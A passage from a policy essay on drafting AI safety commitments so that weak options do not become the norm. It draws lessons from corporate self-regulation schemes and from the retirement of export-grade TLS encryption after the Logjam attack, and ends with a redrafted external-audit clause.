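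In the same speech, Bischoff announced that the council would start scrutinising companies' explanations. Its 2020 review of governance reporting again criticised their quality, and in February 2021, more than twenty years after the code began, the council published separate guidance on writing better ones. Companies had been giving their reasons in public all that time, but few readers seem to have penalised them for poor ones.

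### Membership without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

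*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could meet that requirement by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

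King and Lenox tested the programme using ten years of data from a federal register that has recorded toxic emissions from individual American plants since 1987. Companies had to report these emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

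Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and so were companies that polluted more than similar ones. Members did not improve faster than non-members. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant in a second model that allowed for lasting differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have reported large cuts while doing no better than its competitors outside the programme.

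Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised this method in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. Companies that join may differ from those that don't in ways nobody measured, and few plants changed status during the period, which makes the second model imprecise. Some of the production data were also very poor, since a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They instead used pressures on a company's other plants to estimate the effect of membership. Strict regulation of a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, may make Dow more likely to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. In the 2013 version, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

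The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a safety benefit. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. A programme that spreads good advice may work best when members already want the result.

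From 2005 the association required outside certification, which critics had long called for. It seems to have made little difference. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result proves that the effect was zero. But if a code sets no limit on pollution, a plant can be certified as following it without becoming any cleaner.

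King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which reduced the risk of accidents, according to one detailed study. The industry's association twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The nuclear programme also had fewer members, and they faced less competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason for the programme's results.

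### Removing weak encryption from the web

In web security, engineers eventually removed the weak option. When a browser opens a secure page, it and the server first agree on how to encrypt their traffic, using a standard called TLS. The browser sends a list of the methods it accepts, and the server picks one. They then create a shared secret key, often with a procedure called Diffie–Hellman.

A small example uses the prime number 23 and the base 5. The browser chooses a secret number, say 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The server chooses 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder. Both get 2, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and has to work out one of the secrets. With a prime this small, anyone can try every possibility,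 but with a prime 2,048 bits long, no known method on an ordinary computer is fast enough.

In the 1990s, American law restricted the export of strong encryption. TLS therefore included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods, such as Diffie–Hellman with primes of at most 512 bits. The government relaxed the restrictions around 2000, but many servers kept accepting the weak methods, which seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them.

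In 2015 Adrian and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that it wasn't harmless. Their attack, Logjam, needs someone who can intercept and change traffic between the browser and the server, and it works like this:

1. The browser sends its list, which contains no export-grade methods.
2. The attacker replaces the list with a request for export-grade Diffie–Hellman.
3. The server still permits that method, so it replies with a 512-bit prime and signs the numbers.
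4. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The signature doesn't cover the name of the method, so the browser finds nothing wrong and accepts the short prime.
5. The attacker works out the secret and forges the messages that should have exposed the change. From then on, the attacker can read and alter the traffic.

About 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable to this attack when the team measured them. Preparing to attack a 512-bit prime took a week, after which breaking each connection took about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, one week's preparation was enough to attack roughly 7% of the top million sites.

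Browser makers responded by refusing short primes, and sites that still used them stopped loading until their owners fixed them. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, allows Diffie–Hellman only with approved settings, drops many older ciphers, and has the server sign the whole opening exchange so that the browser can detect any change to its list. A server that also accepts older versions of TLS can still have their weaknesses, so the major browsers dropped the two oldest remaining versions in 2020.

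Removing options had drawbacks. While TLS 1.3 was being drafted, representatives of banks objected that their security teams relied on one of the older key exchanges to inspect traffic inside their own networks. The designers removed it anyway, and the European standards body ETSI then published a variant that made such inspection possible again. The designers also deliberately kept one weaker option in TLS 1.3. It saves time by letting a returning browser send data immediately, but it gives less protection against an attacker who records the message and sends it again.

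### What carries over to AI commitments

The fields differ in who could see the choice, who checked it and who was exposed to a weak one.

| Field | Could outsiders see the choice? | Who checked? | Who was exposed to a weak choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Yes, in the annual report | The company's auditors | Mainly investors and lenders |
| LEED | Yes, both the level and the score | The Green Building Council, point by point | Tenants and, through pollution, the public |
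| UK governance code | Yes, companies had to disclose departures | Mostly shareholders | Mainly shareholders |
| Responsible Care | Hardly, beyond membership itself | The companies, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Neighbours and the rest of the industry |
| Web encryption | Yes, anyone could test a server | Researchers and, automatically, browsers | The site's visitors, even with a modern browser |

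As in the AI cases, visibility seems to have helped only where somebody acted on what they saw. LEED levels appeared on a plaque that tenants and donors valued, and builders aimed for just enough points to reach them. British companies published weak explanations for years with little consequence. If AI companies could earn named levels of safety, many would probably score just above each threshold. That could be an improvement if the thresholds measured something important, but could otherwise waste effort.

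Visibility also depends on data. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made plants report their emissions, and they doubted that anyone could do the same in most industries. AI has no public register as detailed. Researchers can count published frameworks and bug bounties, but they can't yet compare the harm two developers' models cause the way King and Lenox compared plants.

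The September 2026 accord requires auditors to assess whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. This resembles certifying a chemical plant against a code that sets no limit on emissions. Such an audit may still catch carelessness or false claims, but the certification results from Responsible Care give little reason to expect that it will reduce harm by itself. However, AI auditors could have more influence over six closely watched companies than certifiers had over hundreds of plants.

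Logjam is the best guide to cases where one party's weak choice exposes others. A visitor with an up-to-date browser was at risk because the server still permitted export-grade encryption, which the browser would never have requested. Similarly, a person who uses only the most careful developer's model can still be harmed by a cyberattack carried out with a less careful developer's model. A competitor clause is the clause that most resembles an export-grade cipher, because it may sit unused for years until somebody else's behaviour brings the weaker safeguards into effect.

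The comparison with encryption doesn't extend to the remedy. Cryptographers knew that 512-bit primes were too short, and they had well-tested replacements that added little overhead. For many AI risks, nobody has an equally well-tested safeguard to offer, so removing the weak option could leave companies with a duty they can't meet. A handful of browser makers could also enforce the change on millions of sites through a software update. A bank can refuse to buy a model whose developer skipped an external evaluation, but nothing requires other customers to do the same.

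The averages from buildings and chemical plants should also be applied to AI with caution. If 19% of builders construct something greener than they otherwise would have, the environment benefits a little even if the others do nothing new. An average improvement matters much less if a single careless AI developer could do most of the damage.

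## Which drafting approaches keep the weak path from becoming the standard?

People who draft AI commitments can't always delete the weak option the way the designers of TLS 1.3 did. They have several other ways to keep it from becoming the usual choice, all of which work better when readers know which words impose a duty.

### Words with fixed meanings

Internet engineers settled that question for their own documents in 1997. RFC 2119, a short memo by Scott Bradner, gives fixed meanings to the words that internet standards use for requirements:

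- MUST marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD marks something that an engineer can skip for a valid reason in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications.
- MAY marks something truly optional.

A 2017 update, RFC 8174, clarified that the words have these meanings only in capitals, so a lowercase "should" keeps its ordinary meaning.

With this vocabulary, the drafters in Seoul would have had to decide whether assessing a model during training was a SHOULD or a MAY, instead of writing "as appropriate". The capitalized terms would also have made clear whether the four layers of the September 2026 accord are duties or recommendations.

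RFC 2119 does not require anyone to write down their reasons for skipping a SHOULD, so a party can comply by considering the recommendation and then not following it. Departures from internet standards are also easier to notice than departures from AI commitments, because two programs that treat a MUST differently may fail to connect, while nothing breaks when an AI company skips an evaluation. Capitalized keywords like MUST and SHOULD wouldn't have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to another.

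### Deleting the weak path

The simplest repair to the White House clause on marking images replaces "or" with "and":

> The company MUST attach provenance data and a watermark to every image that its service generates.

Requiring both measures removes the option, which an either-or clause allows, of using only the weaker one. With the invented scores used earlier (2 for provenance data, 3 for a watermark, 4 for both), the guarantee rises from 2 to 4.

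After a drafter deletes an option, another part of the text can still leave a weak path, so the drafter has to check the scope and definitions again. "Its service" does not cover images that people make with a downloaded copy of the model, and a company could meet the new clause with a watermark that disappears when someone resizes the image.

Strict wording can also fail because the company abandons it, as Anthropic did with its promise to hold back dangerous models. A notice period would at least give people who rely on a promise time to react:

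> A change that lowers any requirement takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it.

The best evidence for deleting the weak option comes from web encryption, where replacements existed and browsers could enforce the change. Before deleting an option, a drafter could ask whether every company the clause binds could comply on the first day. If any company couldn't, for a reason most people would accept, a fallback is probably better.

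### Allowing the weak path only when a condition holds

A fallback clause needs a condition that someone can check, proof that the company met it, and notice to people who might object. For external evaluation, it might read:

> The company MUST have qualified outside evaluators test each new model before release. It MAY release a model without this testing only if no qualified outside evaluator accepts after a public search of at least 20 business days. In that case, it MUST publish on the day of release the terms it offered and the reasons evaluators gave for declining.

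The EU's Code of Practice has a rule much like this in an appendix to its safety and security chapter. With two exceptions, signatories must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. Evaluators qualify if they have the relevant expertise and technical skill, can keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets.

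The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk the company has already found acceptable. Broadly, the new model can't score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee materially different ways it could cause harm. A cheaper variant of last year's model could qualify, but a flagship that is much better at hacking than its predecessor could not qualify for cyber risk. The exception is therefore fairly narrow for the models that matter most.

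The second exception applies when a company has looked for evaluators and failed to appoint any. The company has to start searching early and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. If the company still can't appoint any evaluators, it can go ahead without them, but it has to account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A company that uses either exception must justify doing so in its model report to the EU's AI Office.

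The Code's requirement to look for evaluators is much stronger than "when available and feasible", the wording in OpenAI's 2025 framework, because the company has to search and then explain itself to a regulator. But the 20-day public call is only an example, so a shorter or private search might be enough. The Code also sets no minimum fee, so a company could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Nor does it say how much a company must adjust its risk estimate for the uncertainty that missing evaluators leave. If a company's limit for some risk is 2% and its own tests suggest 1%, it could account for the uncertainty by adding half a percentage point and releasing the model, or by adding two points and holding it back.

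METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how a company could promise more. One sentence in its summary commits the developer to giving outside evaluators its most capable versions of a model, including ones with minimal safety measures, along with the model's reasoning traces. The sentence's only exception is for similarly safe or safer models. A company that adopted this sentence alone would give up the Code's exception for a failed search for evaluators, and could then be held to the stricter promise under California's SB 53. METR does not present the template as a model of good practice, and warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

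Requiring a company to publish the result of its search can lead it to choose the strong path. In the earlier decision rule, the company saves 8 by taking the weak path and gains 20 if outsiders notice it taking the strong one. Suppose staging a half-hearted search and writing the justification would cost 3, which cuts the saving to 5. With a 20% chance of being noticed, the expected gain from the strong path is only 4, so the company still skips the evaluation. If publishing the result raises that chance to 30%, the expected gain rises to 6, and the company hires the evaluator.

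### How signatories have used the EU rule

There appears to be no public count of how often signatories have relied on either exception since 2025. Signatories send their justifications to the AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish summaries of their reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to build a record of enforcement.

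Some indirect evidence suggests the second exception should seldom be needed for cyber risk. OpenAI, a signatory, had both a US government centre and the security firm Irregular test GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking ability. Qualified evaluators for harmful manipulation may be harder to find, since the methods are newer. Companies also rarely used the fallback in the accounting rules for crops, but their reasons for using it could be checked against market prices. There is no similar check on a company's claim that it couldn't find evaluators.

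The AI Office could publish an annual table of how many decisions about external evaluation relied on each exception. This would show whether the fallback had become the normal path, without revealing trade secrets. The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Ten reports on new models would therefore contain at least 40 decisions about external evaluation.

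### Publishing reasons for a departure

A fallback limits the reasons a company can have for taking the weak path. A "comply or explain" clause accepts any reason, as long as the company publishes it:

> The company SHOULD give outside evaluators at least six weeks with each new model. If it gives them less, it MUST publish the time it gave, a reason specific to that model, and what it did instead.

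This design suits duties where drafters can't predict every good reason for an exception. A company might have only two weeks because it is rushing out a model to fix a dangerous fault in the previous one, and a closed list of excuses would probably omit that case. Unlike a plain SHOULD, the clause also stops a company from departing from the duty without saying so.

Requiring companies to publish a reason for choosing the weaker option fails when the reasons are meaningless, as British companies' reasons often were under their governance code. Requiring a reason "specific to that model" helps a little. A reader can test a reason by asking whether another company could print the same sentence unchanged. "Our internal testing was sufficient" fails because any company could print it, while "Our evaluator's secure facility was closed until 9 March" passes, and a journalist can check it.

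Someone also has to care whether the explanations are adequate. A clause could require a named reader, such as a board committee, to accept or reject each one in writing. The company would still be judging itself, but directors might hesitate to sign an obviously empty explanation.

### Letting an outside body decide what is equivalent

Drafters often add "or an equivalent measure" so that a text doesn't freeze technology in place. If the company decides what is equivalent, the floor drops to whatever it can defend with a straight face. An outside decision closes that gap:

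> The company MAY replace this measure with another only after the named body has confirmed in writing that the replacement protects at least as well against the stated risk. Until then, the original measure applies.

Without the last sentence, a company could apply for approval and use the weaker measure for the months it takes to get an answer.

When the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration orders a repair to a type of aircraft, an owner can propose another way to fix the fault but needs the agency's approval before using it. This allows better methods without leaving the choice to the person who pays for the repair, but it depends on the agency judging the proposals itself. The agency has delegated much of its work certifying new aircraft to manufacturers' employees, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

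No organization in AI has comparable staff and experience. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that would set standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could perhaps judge equivalence too, though they don't propose that. Slow decisions would be a problem. If developers release a major model every four months and each decision takes three months, the non-profit will approve many safeguards just as they become outdated.

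### Requiring the stricter of two measures

An either-or clause guarantees the weaker of its options. Changing a few words makes it guarantee the stronger:

> The company MUST use whichever of the two measures gives more protection against the stated risk.

If a commitment requires the stricter of two options, it guarantees max(s₁, s₂) instead of min(s₁, s₂), in the notation from earlier. American air pollution law has a rule like this for large new plants in areas with poor air quality. A plant must meet the tightest limit in any state's plan for plants of its type or the tightest limit that such plants have achieved in practice, whichever is stricter. However, the owner can avoid a limit from a state's plan by showing that it isn't achievable.

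That law shows that people can work with such wording, but emission rates are much easier to rank than AI safeguards. Which safeguard is stricter can depend on the purpose, as it does for provenance data and watermarks. If a clause doesn't state its purpose, the company could choose one and so decide which measure counts as stricter. If both purposes matter, each has a different stricter measure, so the drafter might as well require both measures.

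The same idea could turn a competitor clause around:

> The company MUST match its own published standard or that of the most careful comparable developer, whichever is stricter.

In the example of three companies with safeguards at 9, 7 and 4, all three would move to 9 instead of 4. But errors would accumulate in this direction too. If each company overestimated its rivals by one point, they would push one another up to 10, perhaps paying for measures that add little safety. Few companies would sign such a clause, since a rival's decisions would determine how much they spend. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's much better safeguards is a far milder version.

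### Giving the weak path an end date

Export-grade encryption stayed on servers for about fifteen years after the law that explained it had changed, because nothing made anyone remove it. An end date prevents this kind of neglect:

> Until 30 June 2027, the company MAY use its own staff to test for this risk. After that date, outside evaluators MUST do it. The signatories MAY extend the date once, by a public vote, for up to six months.

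The clause is useful when the weak path exists because something isn't ready yet, such as when there are too few trained evaluators. It also gives evaluation organizations a reason to hire, since they know when demand will arrive.

Deadlines sometimes slip for good reasons. In March 2020 Mozilla switched off the two oldest remaining versions of TLS in its Firefox browser, then switched them back on because some government websites with information about COVID-19 still needed them. It switched them off again a few months later. Limiting the number and length of extensions allows for such cases without making the deadline meaningless.

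A drafter also has to attach the date to the right event. For an audit, that event is the report, but the accord attaches the date to the hiring of the auditor. Setting a date can't ensure that research succeeds, so if a safeguard depends on research that may fail, it makes more sense to end the weak path a set time after an outside body declares the safeguard ready.

### Giving the two paths different names

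When both paths earn the same label, a company gets no public credit for choosing the harder one. Giving each path its own name can change that without forbidding either, as LEED's levels do for buildings and the Model Openness Framework's classes do for AI releases. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

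| Level | What auditors check | How feasible it was in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
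| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ in how thoroughly an auditor would check a claim, such as a company's statement that it monitors every use of a new model by its own staff. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring and test it on one system. At AAL-2, the auditor could also inspect internal logs and interview the people who run the monitoring. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be confident that the company had not hidden a second, unmonitored copy of the model, which requires methods that don't exist yet.

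Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. This would make the best current practice the minimum. The accord requires less, because it lets a company hire an auditor and give it far less access than the best external evaluators get today.

A graded label can't guarantee a particular level unless some other rule requires one. It also fails if companies leave the grade out of their advertising, since "externally audited" sounds equally good at AAL-1 and AAL-2. A short clause would deal with that:

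> The company MUST NOT describe a model as externally audited without stating the assurance level in the same sentence.

Numbered levels are easier to compare than the eco-labels that Harbaugh and colleagues modelled, because a reader can see which of two levels is higher without studying either. But people who move between schemes can still misread them, because AAL-1 is the lowest level of assurance, while Class I is the highest class of openness in the Model Openness Framework.

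The scheme is less than a year old, and no public data appear to show which levels companies choose. Some of the proposal's contributors have an interest in its success, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a certification company.

### What a grading rubric would detect

Named levels describe an audit, and letter grades could similarly describe a safety framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that reviewers grade each framework from A to F on seven criteria, using 21 more specific indicators. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility and robustness). Three concern whether the company is likely to follow it (feasibility, compliance and empowerment of the staff responsible). The last two are transparency and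 external scrutiny.

Under the rubric, a framework that repeatedly says "where appropriate" should lose marks for transparency, because reviewers can't tell what the company has promised. One that never lets outsiders check anything should score poorly on external scrutiny, and one whose thresholds leave no safety margin should score poorly on robustness.

Grading a document on criteria such as feasibility and credibility would be less reliable at finding a single weak path in an otherwise strong document. For example, a framework might have 30 clear commitments, one of which lets the company use "outside evaluators or an internal review team". A reviewer who forms an overall impression of external scrutiny may hardly notice the "or", although it removes the guarantee of any outside testing. The weak option could even raise the feasibility grade, since it makes the commitment easier to keep.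 The reviewer is supposed to account for the loss of safety in the credibility grade, but the two grades could offset each other in an average.

A grade for a document also can't show which path the company later took. Reviewers could make the rubric more likely to detect either-or clauses by also asking, for each commitment, what is the least a company could do and still comply. They could then test the rubric by changing one "and" to "or" in a framework and grading it again. If no grade changed, the rubric would be too coarse to detect an either-or clause.

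### Redrafting the accord's promise to hire an auditor

The accord's audit commitment shows how these approaches work together. The original calls for an independent external auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, and each company has agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026.

The earlier reading of the accord found that its weakest option only requires a company to sign a contract that day with a firm it chose. Outsiders need never learn the firm's name or findings, and the firm may even have designed the controls it checks.

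Several of the gaps are familiar to the audit profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil it with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gaps are plain from the accord's published terms. The new text below borrows from proposals by Desai and by Brundage and colleagues, and uses the capitalised keywords of RFC 2119.

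1. By 31 December 2026, the company MUST appoint an external auditor and publish its name, the scope of the audit, and all other business between the two in the past two years.
2. The auditor MUST have experience both in testing frontier models and in auditing internal controls, or hire subcontractors who do. It MUST NOT have designed the controls or advised on them.
3. The contract MUST require the auditor to assess whether the controls work as intended and whether they are adequate for the risks named in the accord. The audit MUST reach at least AAL-1, and the auditor MUST list any question it could not answer.
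4. The company MUST give the auditor access to its most capable models, including those that only its own staff use. If the company refuses a request for access or records, the auditor MUST report the refusal.
5. The auditor MUST report to the board committee by 30 June 2027 and every year after that. Within 30 days of each report, the company MUST publish a summary written by the auditor, including the assurance level. The company MAY remove details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets if the auditor confirms that the summary is still accurate.
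6. If no qualified auditor has accepted by 31 December 2026, the company MUST announce this on that day, publish the terms it offered, and open a public call for at least 20 business days. It MUST appoint an auditor by 31 March 2027, when this exception ends.

A company that did the least possible under this text would offer poor terms, announce on 31 December that nobody had accepted them, and appoint a barely qualified firm on 31 March to do a quick audit at AAL-1. Even then, by 30 July 2027 the public would know the firm's name, its other business with the company, what it examined, what it concluded about the controls and which requests the company had refused, all of which might stay private under the original text.

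The new floor still has weaknesses. The company picks and pays the auditor, and a lenient auditor could find almost any control adequate. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a search for other ways to pay auditors. Six companies can't arrange all of that in a single clause. The accord would also remain voluntary, though clearer wording might later be written into law, since Rugaber and colleagues quote a line from the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

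The added cost is hard to estimate, but as a rough guess, eight specialists working for ten weeks at $12,000 a week each would cost $960,000, and the company's own staff time might double that to about $1.9 million. That is about 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but nearly 10% for one that earns $20 million. Desai warns that costly assessments could shut out smaller developers, so an industry-wide version would need a size limit or a cheaper route for low-risk models. The clause adds little or no delay because releases don't have to wait for the audit, but this also means it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model in May.

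A company would probably object most to the third paragraph. It could accept an auditor who checks whether controls work as designed, but argue that there are no agreed standards for judging whether the design is adequate, and that models change too fast for an annual opinion to mean much. The objection has some basis, since Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Existing products also provide only part of the assessment needed. Desai describes a new offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that combines a standard review of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, but this is far from judging whether a frontier model's controls could contain it.

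The clause addresses this by letting the auditor say what it couldn't determine. If the auditor can't tell whether the controls are adequate, directors and customers need to know that, and the company loses only the chance to present a clean audit. To handle rapid change, the auditor could attach conditions to its opinion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that the opinion lapses when the company releases a major new model or changes an important control.

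The company might also worry about exposing secrets. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to the security testers they hire to break into their systems. At least one signatory, Anthropic, has gone further by letting METR read the unredacted version of its August risk report.
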